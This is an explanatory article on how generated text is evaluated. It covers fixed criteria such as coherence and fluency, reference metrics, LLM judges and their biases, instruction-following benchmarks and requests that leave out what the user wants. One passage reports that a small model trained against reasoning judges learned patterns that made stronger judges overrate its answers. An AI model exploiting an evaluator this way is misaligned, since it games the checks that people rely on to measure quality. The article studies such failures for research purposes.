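# Evaluating answers to free-form instructions when quality depends on what the user wants

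## What are the standard criteria for generated text, and where did they come from?

Natural language generation (NLG) is the part of computer science that deals with programs that write text, such as translations, news summaries, replies in a conversation, and now almost anything a person requests. To compare versions of these programs, researchers have settled over some three decades on a stock of criteria, which are qualities to look for in a text, such as whether it is fluent and whether it sticks to its source. Most of the familiar criteria came out of work on a single task, usually summarisation or dialogue. They are fixed criteria, meaning that researchers chose them once for that task and apply them unchanged to every input. Large language models (LLMs) complicate this because their users write free-form instructions, which are requests in their own words that belong to no predefined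 task. Whether an answer is good then depends partly on what the user meant and what that user likes.

In *NLG Evaluation*, Reiter (2026) reviewed the 25 papers from the 1990 international conference on natural language generation (NLG) and found no structured quantitative test in any of them. Researchers defended their systems on linguistic or engineering grounds. Twenty years later, the wider community expected translation papers to report a BLEU score and summarisation papers to report a ROUGE score. Researchers who used human judgments instead mostly asked people to rate texts on a scale or rank a set of texts on some quality.

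### Comparison with a reference text

The ideal way to compare two systems is to have people score their outputs. Sai, Mohankumar and Khapra (2020) explain in *A Survey of Evaluation Metrics Used for NLG Systems* that this takes skilled raters, elaborate guidelines and perhaps days of waiting after every small change to a model, so the community settled for automatic metrics. The classic ones compare the output with a reference text, an answer that a person wrote for the same input. BLEU, the main metric for machine translation, measures how many of the output's word sequences also occur in the reference and penalises outputs that are too short. ROUGE, from summarisation, counts the word sequences that a summary shares with one or more reference summaries.

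Word overlap is a rough guide to shared meaning. In one of Sai and colleagues' examples, the reference translation calls the grapefruit "my most loved fruit". One candidate changes a single word, giving "my most expensive fruit", while another has "my favorite fruit" and rephrases the rest. The first candidate gets the meaning wrong but overlaps far more with the reference than the second does.

Critics repeatedly published this kind of objection, but the metrics kept spreading, including to tasks they weren't designed for. *Deconstructing NLG Evaluation* (Zhou, Daumé and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 61 practitioners, and 57% said they always or often used metrics from other NLG tasks. This causes the most trouble in dialogue, because a remark can have many good replies and the reference contains only one. *USR* (Mehri and Eskenazi, 2020) demonstrated the problem with a program that answers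 every remark with the same string of the ten most common tokens in the dataset. It scored 25.6 on a word-overlap metric, 3.6 points higher than a trained dialogue model.

### Ratings on named criteria

The usual criteria for summarisation are the four used in *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020): coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The study collected summaries of 100 news articles, each summarised by 16 systems. Five crowd workers and three experts who had written about summarisation scored every summary from 1 to 5 on each criterion. The list follows a 2019 paper by Kryściński and colleagues, and the definitions of coherence and fluency draw on quality questions from the Document Understanding Conference, an older series of shared summarisation tasks.

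No single list of criteria is as well established for dialogue, but the questions Mehri and Eskenazi asked their raters are typical. Six dialogue researchers rated replies from two collections of conversations on five qualities and then on overall quality.

| Criterion | Task | What the rater decides |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Summarisation | Do the sentences build into an organised whole, or are they a heap of related facts? |
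| Consistency | Summarisation | Does the source article support every statement? |
| Fluency | Summarisation | Is each sentence free of errors in grammar, capitalisation and formatting? |
| Relevance | Summarisation | Does the summary keep the important content and leave out the rest? |
| Understandable | Dialogue | Does the reply make sense after what came before? |
| Natural | Dialogue | Would a person plausibly say this? |
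| Maintains context | Dialogue | Does the reply validly continue the conversation? |
| Interesting | Dialogue | Is the reply dull or interesting? |
| Uses knowledge | Dialogue | How well does the reply use the fact that the system had to work from? |

Dialogue researchers also very often use the terms "engagingness" and "appropriateness". Engagingness is close to "interesting". Appropriateness is roughly whether a reply suits the conversation so far, which is close to "maintains context".

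Mehri and Eskenazi found "interesting" a difficult criterion because some people find football interesting and others do not. They wrote a clear definition into the instructions, which they acknowledged was somewhat rigid. This removed differences between raters from the data instead of measuring them. They left "overall quality" more loosely defined, and these differences reappeared. For each rater, they fitted a regression that predicted the overall score from the five specific scores. One rater gave most weight to naturalness, another to the use of knowledge. Mehri and Eskenazi concluded that individuals define good dialogue differently, and suggested that future work might tailor a metric to one person.

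The criterion names in the table don't have fixed meanings. Belz, Mille and Thomson (2025), in *Standard Quality Criteria Derived from Current NLP Evaluations for Guiding Evaluation Design*, cite three papers from 2020 that all report "fluency". One simply had raters judge the fluency of a question, the second meant grammatical well-formedness, and the third meant grammar together with correct logic. This makes it hard to compare one claim that a system "improves fluency" with another. To address this, they propose QCET, a taxonomy of 114 criterion names with standard definitions, derived from surveys covering 933 evaluation experiments. They decide whether two experiments measure the same thing by asking what makes a system better in each. For example, a 2002 study timed eight people booking flights, and a 2009 study timed 200 people running searches. In both, a better system lets the user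 finish sooner, so both measure task completion speed.

QCET also sorts criteria by what an evaluator has to look at. A rater can judge fluency from the output alone. Preservation of meaning also requires the input, BLEU requires a target text, and task completion speed requires a user outside the system with a task to complete. For one class of criteria, which Belz and colleagues call features, neither end of the scale is better in itself. Simple wording, for example, is the goal of a text simplifier but may be a fault in a story. All four SummEval criteria concern the summary alone or the summary and its article, and none requires the rater to know who will read the summary.

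### How to check an evaluator

Every automatic method is judged against human scores, so it is important to check first whether the human raters agree with each other. The simplest measure is percentage agreement. If two raters each pick the better text in ten pairs and make the same choice in eight, they agree 80% of the time. Some of that agreement is luck, since two people choosing by coin toss would agree on about five pairs. Coefficients such as Krippendorff's alpha correct for luck. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

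By this measure, SummEval's criteria were hard to apply. Agreement was 0.49 among the crowd workers and only 0.41 among the experts. The experts reached 0.71 after revisiting the scores on which they differed widely, but they could see one another's scores while doing so, so independent raters would not be expected to agree as closely. The two groups' average scores were almost uncorrelated. For a summary containing the phrase "caught on camera camera camera", the experts gave 1.7 for fluency and a perfect 5 for consistency. The crowd workers gave it 2.8 and 3.2, apparently because they noticed that something was wrong and marked it down on every criterion. *Beyond N-Grams* (2025), a study of summarisation in several languages, reports agreement of about zero in earlier trials with the same four criteria, after which the study kept only coherence and consistency.

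An automatic evaluator faces a different test, which is whether it puts texts in the same order as people do. Rank correlation measures this. Suppose people rank three summaries A, B, C from best to worst, and the evaluator ranks them B, A, C. Of the three possible pairs it has two in the right order and one in the wrong order. Kendall's tau is the number of right pairs minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the total:

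τ = (2 − 1) / 3 ≈ 0.33

Spearman's rho uses the distance between each text's two ranks. Here A and B are each one place off and C is where it should be, so with n = 3 texts:

ρ = 1 − 6(1² + 1² + 0²) / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − 12/24 = 0.5

Both measures run from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for an identical one.

Fabbri and colleagues used tau to compare how metrics and experts' scores ranked whole systems. On coherence, tau was only 0.07 for the commonly reported ROUGE-L and 0.12 for BLEU. Several metrics did much better on consistency, with one ROUGE variant at 0.71, though Fabbri and colleagues suspect that this had to do with how heavily the systems of the time copied from the article. A system that copies is rarely unfaithful and also scores well on overlap.

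When the human data consist of choices between two answers, the natural measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the evaluator picks the answer that people preferred. Guessing gives 50%. If there are no ties, τ = 2 × accuracy − 1, so an accuracy of 80% corresponds to a tau of 0.6. A paper that reports percentages can therefore look far more successful than one that reports correlations, even when their evaluators agree with people equally often.

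### The LLM judge

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted or trained to score or compare texts. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang et al., 2023) was the first systematic study of the idea and described the forms it still takes. The judge can compare two answers to a question and name the better one or declare a tie, or it can score a single answer. In either case, it can also be given a reference solution, which helps with mathematics.

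When a judge compares answers in pairs, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of answers (ten answers make 45 pairs). Scoring each answer separately avoids this, but the scores can miss small differences and drift when the judge model changes. The choice matters a good deal for weaker judges. In *LLM Comparative Assessment* (2023), the best moderate-sized model at scoring summaries directly reached Spearman correlations of 0.1 to 0.2 with human ratings, while most models with at least three billion parameters reached 0.3 to 0.5 when they compared summaries in pairs.

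Zheng and colleagues tested their judges on 80 two-turn questions with expert votes, and on conversations from a public website where visitors asked two anonymous models the same question and voted for the better reply. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. *MindTailor* (2026), a paper on emotional-support systems, reports that human agreement in the same data was about 81% without ties and 63% with "tie" as a third label, and uses both numbers as its benchmark. Its own three judge models agreed with each other on 66% to 76% of comparisons when ties were included and 82% to 91% when they were not, so an agreement percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how ties were handled.

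The 2023 judges also tended to favour an answer because of its position, a bias researchers have seen in human decisions too. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of two very similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict only 65% of the time and Claude-v1 only 24%. When they padded answers by restating a list without adding anything new, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version in 91% of cases and GPT-4 in 9%. Those models and the exact rates are long obsolete. A simple precaution against order effects is to ask twice with the answers swapped and count a win only if the verdict holds both times.

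Nothing so far tells the judge what "better" means. Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, supplied that by putting the existing criteria into the prompt. Their prompt for coherence describes the task, then gives SummEval's definition of coherence nearly word for word. The model first writes its own evaluation steps (read the article, find the main points, compare the summary, assign a score) and then fills in a form with a number from 1 to 5. Since models tend to answer 3 over and over, Liu and colleagues replaced the single number with an average over the possible scores, each weighted by the probability that the model gives it:

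score = Σ p(sᵢ) × sᵢ

A model that puts 60% on a 3 and 40% on a 4 thus returns 3.4, which breaks many ties.

With GPT-4 as the judge, G-Eval's scores had an average Spearman correlation of 0.514 with SummEval's expert ratings across the four criteria, compared with 0.165 for ROUGE-L and 0.474 for the best earlier evaluator. These figures compare individual summaries, so they are not comparable to the system-level tau values above. *A Closer Look into Using Large Language Models for Automatic Evaluation* (2023) reports that the evaluation steps the judge writes for itself do not always help, but that asking it to explain its rating consistently does. Liu and colleagues found that G-Eval scored GPT-3.5's summaries higher than human-written ones even when human judges preferred the human-written ones. They called this result preliminary because the human judges hardly agreed with one another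 on those comparisons (an alpha of 0.07).

G-Eval is now dated, but newer work still follows the same pattern. *Decoupling Task-Solving and Output Formatting in LLM Generation* (2025) tests its judges on SummEval's 1,600 summaries, with the same four criteria and a scale from 1 to 5. The method does not depend on those criteria, because the prompt can contain any definition, including a rubric (an explicit list of criteria) written for one request.

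### What researchers do now

*What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest picture of current evaluation practice. Yang and colleagues used language models to read 14,171 papers published at four conferences between 2020 and 2025. Three models answered four yes-or-no questions about each paper: whether it generates natural language, and whether it uses automatic metrics, an LLM judge or human evaluation. A majority vote settled each answer, and another model checked the results against the full text. Yang and colleagues then kept only papers on the 30 most common text-generation tasks, which left 3,334. On a sample of 110 papers labelled by hand, the final labels were right about LLM judges 95% of the time and about human evaluation 90% of the time. They were right only 77% of the time about whether a paper concerned text generation, mostly because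 they included too many papers, but restricting the set to the 30 tasks removed many of the papers wrongly included.

LLM judges appeared in under 1% of these papers before 2023 and in 46% in 2025, while human evaluation fell from 51% to 43% over the six years. In a regression that allows for year, venue and task, papers with an LLM judge were 1.28 times as likely to include human evaluation too, which suggests that LLM judges were not simply replacing it. About 95% of papers use automatic metrics, and BLEU still featured in 62% of translation papers in 2025. Authors seldom state what such a metric is supposed to measure. Two annotators who read 50 papers closely agreed that the authors had named a criterion for only 21% of the metrics. Engagingness and appropriateness remain the human evaluation criteria most distinctive of dialogue. Fluency is now used much less often as a criterion there,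 probably because nearly every modern system is fluent.

Yang and colleagues found 254 papers that explicitly compared an LLM judge with human ratings. That is under 8% of all 3,334 papers in the study, but 37% of the 679 that used an LLM judge. In 2025, 16% of all papers reported such a comparison and 46% used a judge, so roughly one in three papers with a judge reported a check. This is better than "under 8%" suggests, but it still supports Reiter's complaint that many researchers use LLM judges without finding out whether they work for the case at hand.

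Where judges have been checked against people, their agreement depends on the criterion. Annotators went through 70 papers by hand and collected every correlation between judge and human scores. The median correlation was moderately high for overall quality, but near or below 0.4 for fluency and coherence, with a wide spread between papers. Judges also matched people poorly on whether a text was useful for its task. The low correlation for fluency may be partly an artefact, because if almost every text deserves a 5, judges have few real differences to detect. This explanation is less convincing for usefulness, since there is little reason to think every text deserves full marks.

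### Instruction, intent and preference

Yang and colleagues excluded papers on instruction following, reasoning that these measure compliance with constraints rather than text quality. Their figures therefore describe tasks such as summarisation and translation, where the task determines much of what a good output has to do. With a free-form instruction, that information has to come from the user, and the typed instruction contains only part of it.

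Suppose a tenant types, "Write a reply to my landlord about the rent increase." The instruction is those words, and a cheerful letter accepting the new rent would satisfy them. The intent is what the tenant is trying to achieve, whether or not the request mentions it, perhaps to refuse the increase and stay on good terms. Two drafts might both refuse clearly and politely, but one is four lines long and the other is a full page that opens with thanks for last winter's boiler repair. The choice between them is a matter of preference, meaning how a particular user ranks answers that would all serve the stated request. Another tenant with the same intent might choose the other draft.

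The distinction comes from a philosophical debate about what an AI system should be aligned with. *Position* (2024) lists three options, which are that an agent can do what a person instructs, what they intend, or what their behaviour reveals they prefer. Relying on instructions alone is risky because a system may take them literally. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) gives the example of King Midas, whose wish that everything he touched turn to gold was granted literally. Relying on preferences is also limited, because *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) points out that behaviour is reliable evidence only about choices people face in real life, so a tenant who has never disputed his rent has left no evidence of how firm a letter he likes.

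## Why do these criteria misjudge answers to free-form instructions?

When a criterion made for summaries is applied to a free-form instruction, it may depend on an input that doesn't exist or reward the opposite of what the user wanted. The list of criteria may also leave out what the user asked for. Some criteria no longer distinguish between answers because nearly every answer passes.

### How a fixed list goes wrong

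SummEval's relevance criterion requires a source article, which someone who types "Write a toast for my sister's wedding" doesn't supply. Many older criteria also depend on a particular kind of input. *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics* (Sai, Dixit and colleagues, 2021) lists the criteria commonly used for six tasks, from translation to image captioning. Only fluency is listed for all six. Several of the others make sense only when there is, for example, a table of data that the text should cover or an image that the caption should describe.

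An LLM judge will usually return a score even when a criterion doesn't suit the text. In *MIRROR*, a paper on training small models to write like a particular user, Lai, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a judge rate paper titles on SummEval's four criteria. A title is a single phrase with no sentences to organise, so it is hard to say what the coherence scores measure. They averaged between 4.44 and 4.50 out of 5, lower than those for any other criterion.

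A higher score on a criterion can also indicate a worse answer. If a user asks for a nonsense poem in which no line follows from the one before, a poem that deserves 5 for coherence has failed. A teacher who asks for a paragraph with ten spelling mistakes for pupils to find needs a text with a low fluency score. A judge that applies the standard definitions to these requests will rank worse answers above better ones.

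More often, each criterion is sound but the list omits what the user asked for. The instruction "Explain inflation to a ten-year-old in under 100 words, as a dialogue" specifies a reader, a length and a format. A clear and accurate 400-word essay for adults could get full marks on all four criteria but meet none of these requirements.

Finally, a criterion doesn't help compare answers when almost all of them meet it. In the test with paper titles, Lai and colleagues compared four settings of their training method, and average fluency scores ranged from 4.98 to 5.00. In an average of four criteria, fluency adds about 1.25 points to every system's score without distinguishing between the systems. Fabbri and colleagues cite a related problem from before LLM judges, a 2019 study in which standard summarisation metrics agreed with one another on the weaker summaries from an older shared evaluation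 but diverged widely on the better summaries from newer models.

### The landlord's letter

Suppose two models answer this request from a tenant: "Reply to my landlord in two sentences. Turn down the rent rise, but keep us on good terms."

Reply A: "Thank you for your letter of [date] regarding the rent. We have given your proposal careful thought. Unfortunately, we are unable to accept an increase to [amount]. We hope that you will understand our position. We value our good relationship with you and look forward to its continuing."

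Reply B: "Hi, we can't agree to the rent rise, sorry. We like renting from you and hope to carry on as we are."

There is no source article, so the judge has to treat the request as the source. The scores below are invented, but a careful rater could defend each of them.

| Criterion | Reply A | Reply B | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 5 | 4 | A builds up to its refusal, while B's two sentences simply sit side by side |
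| Consistency | 5 | 5 | Neither contradicts the request |
| Fluency | 5 | 4 | B tacks "sorry" onto the end of a sentence |
| Relevance | 5 | 5 | Both contain the refusal and the goodwill |
| Average | 5.0 | 4.5 | |

Reply A wins, even though Reply B is what the tenant asked for. Reply A has five sentences instead of two, and the tenant can't send it without filling in the gaps.

Changing the weights doesn't help. If each criterion i has a weight wᵢ, A's lead over B is the weighted sum of the differences between their scores:

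lead = Σ wᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ) = w(coherence) + w(fluency)

If no weight is negative, this is never below zero, so B can at most tie, and only if coherence and fluency both have zero weight. The four scores don't include the information that would put B ahead.

The obvious fix is to add a fifth criterion, "follows the instruction". Suppose A gets 3 for it and B gets 5. With equal weights, both answers average 4.6. For B to win, the new criterion must carry more than a fifth of the total weight or be a condition that an answer must meet before style counts. The judge must also recognise that the placeholders are a fault, though the request doesn't mention them, and many requests don't state a length either.

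### Can evaluators tell whether an answer follows the instruction?

"Follows the instruction" is also a fixed criterion, because its wording is the same for every request. It corrects the list of criteria only if people and automatic evaluators can apply it. Two datasets from 2023 tested whether they can, with models that are now obsolete.

Skopek, Aralikatte and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Better Evaluation of Instruction-Following*, studied tasks close to ordinary summarisation. Their dataset, riSum, uses 100 documents of 100 to 500 words from ten sources, including emails, news stories, Reddit posts and Yelp reviews. GPT-4 wrote three instructions for each document. An instruction might ask for the purpose of one agreement mentioned in a business email, rather than a general summary. Three other language models answered all 300 instructions. At least three people rated each of the 900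 answers, first deciding whether it followed the instruction and then scoring how well from 1 to 5.

The raters agreed moderately on the yes-or-no question, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.54 across the whole dataset, but much less on the five-point score, where alpha was 0.11. They could often tell whether an answer followed the instruction, but they had no common scale for how well it did so.

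Skopek and colleagues then compared automatic evaluators with these ratings. For the yes-or-no question, they used the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that an evaluator scores a random answer that followed its instruction above a random one that did not. Guessing gives 50%. They also checked whether each evaluator ranked the three answers to an instruction as people did. The table gives this agreement as Kendall's tau, converted from the paper's distances.

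| Evaluator | Separates answers that followed the instruction | Ranking of answers (tau) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of words | 42.2% | −0.03 |
| ROUGE, with references written by a PaLM 2 model | 71.1% | 0.07 |
| ROUGE, with references written by GPT-4 | 79.5% | 0.29 |
| The same PaLM 2 model as a judge | 81.7% | 0.26 |

The paper concludes that metrics such as ROUGE are not effective at measuring instruction following. Its results are more mixed, because ROUGE did about as well as the best judge when GPT-4 wrote the references. But each of those references was a good answer to the same instruction, and ROUGE used no other information about what the instruction asked for. It did much worse when a weaker model wrote the references. A free-form request that nobody has made before has no reference, and if a good one were available, the user could simply take it as the answer.

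riSum compares whole metrics and does not test SummEval's four criteria one by one. It also avoids the problem of the missing source, since every instruction concerns a document. Nishida, Nishida and Saito (2026), in *InstructSum*, offer a newer benchmark for instruction following in summarisation.

Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, built a harder test, LLMBar, which comes closer to the landlord's letter. It has 419 instructions, each with one answer that follows it and one that departs from it. In 319 of the pairs, the adversarial set, the answer that departs from the instruction tends to look better. Zeng and colleagues made the largest group, 134 pairs, in four steps:

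1. Take an instruction and search the same dataset for another that is closely related but asks for something different.
2. Have a weak model answer the original instruction, and pair its answer with a stronger writer's answer to the related one.
3. Show the pair to four ChatGPT judges in both orders, which gives eight votes, and discard it if most of the votes are right.
4. Check by hand that one answer is objectively better, and otherwise edit the pair or drop it.

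So a plain list of questions to ask a landlord might be paired with a polished list of tips for choosing a landlord. GPT-4 wrote the related instruction for 92 of the remaining adversarial pairs and a good-looking but unhelpful answer for another 47. The researchers wrote the other 46 pairs themselves.

The last step in building LLMBar removed pairs in which the choice was a matter of taste. As a result, experts agreed on 57 of 60 sampled adversarial pairs (95%). LLMBar therefore tests whether a judge can recognise when an answer departs from the instruction, but not whether it can tell which of two acceptable answers a particular user would prefer.

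With a plain prompt, GPT-4 chose correctly in 93.5% of the 100 ordinary pairs but only 73.1% of the adversarial ones. Zeng and colleagues tried several ways of improving on this:

| Prompt for the GPT-4 judge | Accuracy on adversarial pairs |
|---|---|
| Plain | 73.1% |
| With general rules, such as putting honest execution of the instruction first | 80.8% |
| Rules, and reasoning before the verdict | 76.6% |
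| Rules, and criteria that the judge writes for the request | 82.0% |
| Rules, such criteria, and the judge's own reference answer | 82.8% |

Most of the gain came from the general rules, which are the same for every request. This is some evidence that the right fixed criterion can help a lot. Asking for reasoning first lowered accuracy, apparently because the reasoning was often biased towards the more polished answer.

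Reward models, which score answers as a stand-in for human preference, usually to train another model, did far worse. Two of them, and a similar model that picks the better of two answers, were right on only 31% to 38% of the adversarial pairs. This is worse than random guessing and means that they usually chose the attractive answer. Zeng and colleagues also tried a few instructions that deliberately ask for an unhelpful answer, which pose the same problem as the nonsense poem, and found them challenging for judges too.

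ChatGPT judges had helped to select the adversarial pairs for difficulty, so the 73% figure is weak evidence of how often GPT-4 erred in everyday use. It is also a poor guide to current judges, because the largest models of 2026 are far stronger than GPT-4 was, and it would be surprising if they still erred as often on pairs chosen to be hard for ChatGPT. Small judges still make many errors on these pairs. *VERA* (2026), which proposes a way of updating a judge periodically, reports that its method raised accuracy on the same adversarial set from 59.6% to 65.0% for a judge with 8 billion parameters, and from 57.1% to 70.2% for one with 14 billion. Both improved scores are below GPT-4's score with a plain prompt in 2023.

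Newer judges often reason at length before giving a verdict. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) used such judges to train other models on tasks where no program can check the answer. The reasoning judges produced better models than judges without reasoning did, provided they had been trained on a stronger judge's reasoning and used enough reasoning effort. But with enough training, a model as small as Llama-3.1-8B learned patterns that led much stronger judges, including GPT-4.1, to overrate its answers. So an evaluator that is rarely wrong on existing answers can still be a poor training target, because training pushes a model toward the answers that the evaluator overrates.

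### Scores that mix up the criteria

An evaluator may also fail to keep the criteria separate, and then the name of a score is a poor guide to what it measures. People do separate them to some extent. When Sai and colleagues compared human scores across their six tasks, Kendall's tau between pairs of criteria was mostly below 0.5. The highest value, 0.76, was between how interesting and how enjoyable a dialogue was.

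A metric that gives one number cannot reproduce several judgments that vary independently. In 2021, before LLM judges were common, Sai and colleagues tested 25 automatic metrics against 18 criteria and found that, for most tasks, no metric correlated well with human scores on all of them. They then wrote 34 templates for altering a text in a controlled way. For example, changing "Cameron is the director of Titanic" to "Kate is the director of Titanic" damages correctness but not fluency, while changing "2 hours" to "two hours" should affect nothing. People indicated how much they would change their scores after each alteration, and for several templates the changes in the metrics' scores did not match theirs.

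An LLM judge can at least produce a separate score for each criterion. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, tested whether these scores were really separate with a similar experiment on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Prometheus, a smaller model trained for evaluation. They read about 300 papers and defined 11 common criteria. They then designed 18 ways to damage a text, each aimed at one criterion and any broader criterion that includes it, and applied them to 1,000 texts from summarisation, paraphrasing and table description. Forty annotators checked a sample. When given the most detailed definitions, they agreed with the design 94.4% of the time about which criteria a change should affect.

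These are some of the average drops in GPT-3.5's scores on a five-point scale:

| Damage to the text | Criterion it targets | Drop on that criterion | Drop on coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradict the source | Non-contradiction | 3.68 | 2.91 |
| Misspell words | Grammaticality | 3.65 | 1.16 |
| Put the sentences in the wrong order | Coherence | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Delete a sentence | Informativeness | 0.11 | 0.09 |

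Coherence scores hardly fell when the sentences were out of order, but they dropped sharply when an orderly text contradicted its source. The contradiction also lowered the fluency score by 2.80 points, though a false sentence can be fluent. GPT-4 was better at lowering the scores that should fall, but worse at keeping the others unchanged. Prometheus was the worst at both.

More detailed definitions did not solve this, as GPT-3.5 behaved almost identically with brief ones. The pattern remained even when Hu and colleagues removed the criterion from the prompt. Telling the model to consider only the stated criterion brought slight and unstable improvements. Hu and colleagues suspect that model judges apply a default standard of quality, sensitive to grammar and contradictions, whatever the prompt says. SummEval's crowd workers did this too.

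If the scores overlap this much, an average of four criteria partly counts one impression four times. In the landlord example, the overlap might even lead to the right verdict, because a judge that noticed the five sentences might take marks off reply A under "relevance", and B would win. But anyone who read the four scores would misunderstand what was wrong with A.

Hu and colleagues left out subjective criteria such as interestingness and studied only tasks where the input largely determines the output, so free-form answers could behave differently. Their judges are also old. Lai and colleagues' results with paper titles show a weak sign of improvement. Fluency scores stayed at 4.98 or above while average consistency ranged from 4.69 to 4.88, so faults in content evidently did not lower the fluency scores much. But nobody had planted errors in those titles, which made this a much easier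 test than Hu and colleagues' experiment.

### The case for fixed criteria

Still, fixed criteria have advantages that are hard to replace, and the main one is that they make ratings comparable. If every request had its own criteria, a 4 on one request could not be compared with a 4 on another. *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (2024) argues that researchers urgently need standard procedures for human evaluation, so that ratings are reproducible over time and a collection of ratings can grow to include new systems.

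*Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022), another study of summarisation, argues that results are more reliable and objective when researchers specify clearly which qualities they are measuring. This is a reason to settle the criteria before looking at the answers, but it supports fixed criteria only indirectly, because a researcher could settle them separately for each request. The paper mentions a maximum length as an example of a requirement that could help define a summarisation task.

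Fixed criteria are also easy to reuse. Once someone has written the definitions, the same prompt works for thousands of answers, and nobody has to ask the users what they meant. Fixed criteria also catch basic defects, such as misspellings and invented facts. A letter full of misspellings is bad for almost any tenant, and even GPT-3.5 reliably detected misspellings. A consistency score is well suited to catching invented facts. In one of Lai and colleagues' examples, an earlier personalisation method wrote an abstract for a paper on navigation for blind people and made up a study with 11 participants.

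*MIRROR* (October 2026) still uses SummEval's criteria because of such defects. Lai and colleagues argue that models trained to imitate a user's style tend to lose accuracy and completeness. To check for this, they had an open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, score each answer from 1 to 5 on the four criteria, then took the unweighted average. This is a reasonable test of whether personalisation has damaged the writing, and it allows several training methods to be compared on the same scale. Small differences deserve caution, though, because the paper gives no margin of error. Across the four training settings for paper titles, the overall average ranged only from 4.65 to 4.74.

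The score cannot show whether the writing suits the user. The judge sees only the task x and one answer y, so its score is a function s(x, y) that does not depend on the user's earlier writing, h. If two people with opposite tastes make the same request and receive the same answer, the score is the same for both.

The consistency criterion can even penalize the user's own answer. In one example, the task is to write a headline for a short article about clothes from H&M. The user's headline names two fashion models whom the article text in the prompt never mentions, so a judge that followed the definition of consistency would have to mark it down for unsupported facts.

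Lai and colleagues measure fit to the user separately. Their judge lists the points of content and the features of style in the model's answer and in the text the user wrote, and compares the lists. For paper titles, the better of their two methods scored about 0.48 out of 1 on content by this measure, although its titles averaged around 4.7 out of 5 on the four fixed criteria. A title with a low match can still be good, because an abstract can have several good titles. The user might have been happy with any of them, but neither score involves asking the user.

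## How much of what users want is missing from their instructions?

A request is underspecified when it omits information needed to tell which answer is best. *AmbigNLG* (Niwa and Iso, 2024) describes this using the set V of all valid answers to the request as written and the subset D that the user would want. If D is smaller than V, an answer can follow the request and still disappoint the user.

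A judge who sees only the request can check whether an answer belongs to V but has to guess what is in D. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "Is coffee good for you?" One judge might picture a healthy adult and approve of an answer about antioxidants and alertness, while another might picture someone with high blood pressure and reject the same answer. A better definition of relevance would not settle this disagreement, because the judges are assuming different users.

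### Kinds of missing information

To see how common this is, Malaviya and colleagues took 3,580 queries from five datasets that researchers use to compare language models. About 70% came from Chatbot Arena, the voting website that Zheng and colleagues used. GPT-4o sorted the queries into types, and a query could belong to more than one.

| Type | What the request leaves open | Example | Share of queries |
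|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | A fact without which no useful answer is possible | What is the best team in the league? | 18% |
| Ambiguous | Which of several meanings the user has in mind | What is a transformer? | 2% |
| Subjective | The opinions or values behind the question | Who is the greatest philosopher from the 20th century? | 19% |
| Open-ended | Which of many possible detailed answers would suit the user | Can you summarize recent work on mRNAs? | 76% |

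The 76% overstates the problem, because users may not care which of the many possible detailed answers to an open-ended question they get. The low figure for ambiguity is more informative, because much of the earlier research on clarifying questions dealt with ambiguous or incomplete inputs. In these datasets, the wording seldom has two meanings, and the missing information is usually about the user or the kind of answer they want.

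*Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) separates the gaps in a request that matter to the user from those that don't. If someone asks for a list of senior employees, "senior" could refer to age, rank or joining date. The paper represents a user by the set of such choices they care about, and treats any reasonable assumption about the rest as acceptable. The size of the set measures how underspecified the request is, so the same words can be complete for one user and badly underspecified for another.

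### Writing the missing context

Malaviya and colleagues proposed supplying the judge with a made-up but plausible context, written as follow-up questions with answers. They built it in four steps:

1. GPT-4o, Claude-3.5-Sonnet and Gemini-1.5-Pro each decided whether a query needed more context. All three said yes for 1,881 queries, or 53%.
2. The models wrote follow-up questions, each with a set of possible answers. For a five-day trip to Switzerland, one question asks about the budget and offers "economy", "mid-range" and "luxury". The researchers kept one model's list for each query, chosen at random.
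3. The same three models voted on whether each question was important. Only questions with three votes survived, which left about nine per query.
4. GPT-4o picked one answer to each question, so that together they described a consistent user.

The researchers then had 251 people check the material for 154 queries. By majority vote, they judged about 90% of the answer sets realistic, 80% diverse and 75% complete. They found only about 76% of the questions important, although all three models had approved every question.

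The experiment compared three settings. In the usual one, neither the models that write the answers nor the judges get any context. In the second, only the judges get it. In the third, the models also get it in their prompt. Three pairs of models competed in each setting. Five LLM judges, excluding the two models being compared, compared the answers to all 1,881 queries, and three people compared the answers to 100 queries per pair and setting.

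### What changed when judges saw the context

The table gives the average share of raters who chose the majority verdict.

| Competing models | Raters | No context | Judges only | Models and judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-Flash | People | 70.7% | 75.0% | 76.0% |
| | LLM judges | 68.0% | 78.3% | 74.5% |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B | People | 66.0% | 71.3% | 74.7% |
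| | LLM judges | 64.0% | 74.6% | 74.9% |
| Gemma-2-27B and Jamba-1.5-Large | People | 71.3% | 74.0% | 74.3% |
| | LLM judges | 73.2% | 81.0% | 75.9% |

Context raised agreement in every comparison. The rise was statistically significant in all six comparisons for LLM judges but in only one of six for people, who rated far fewer queries.

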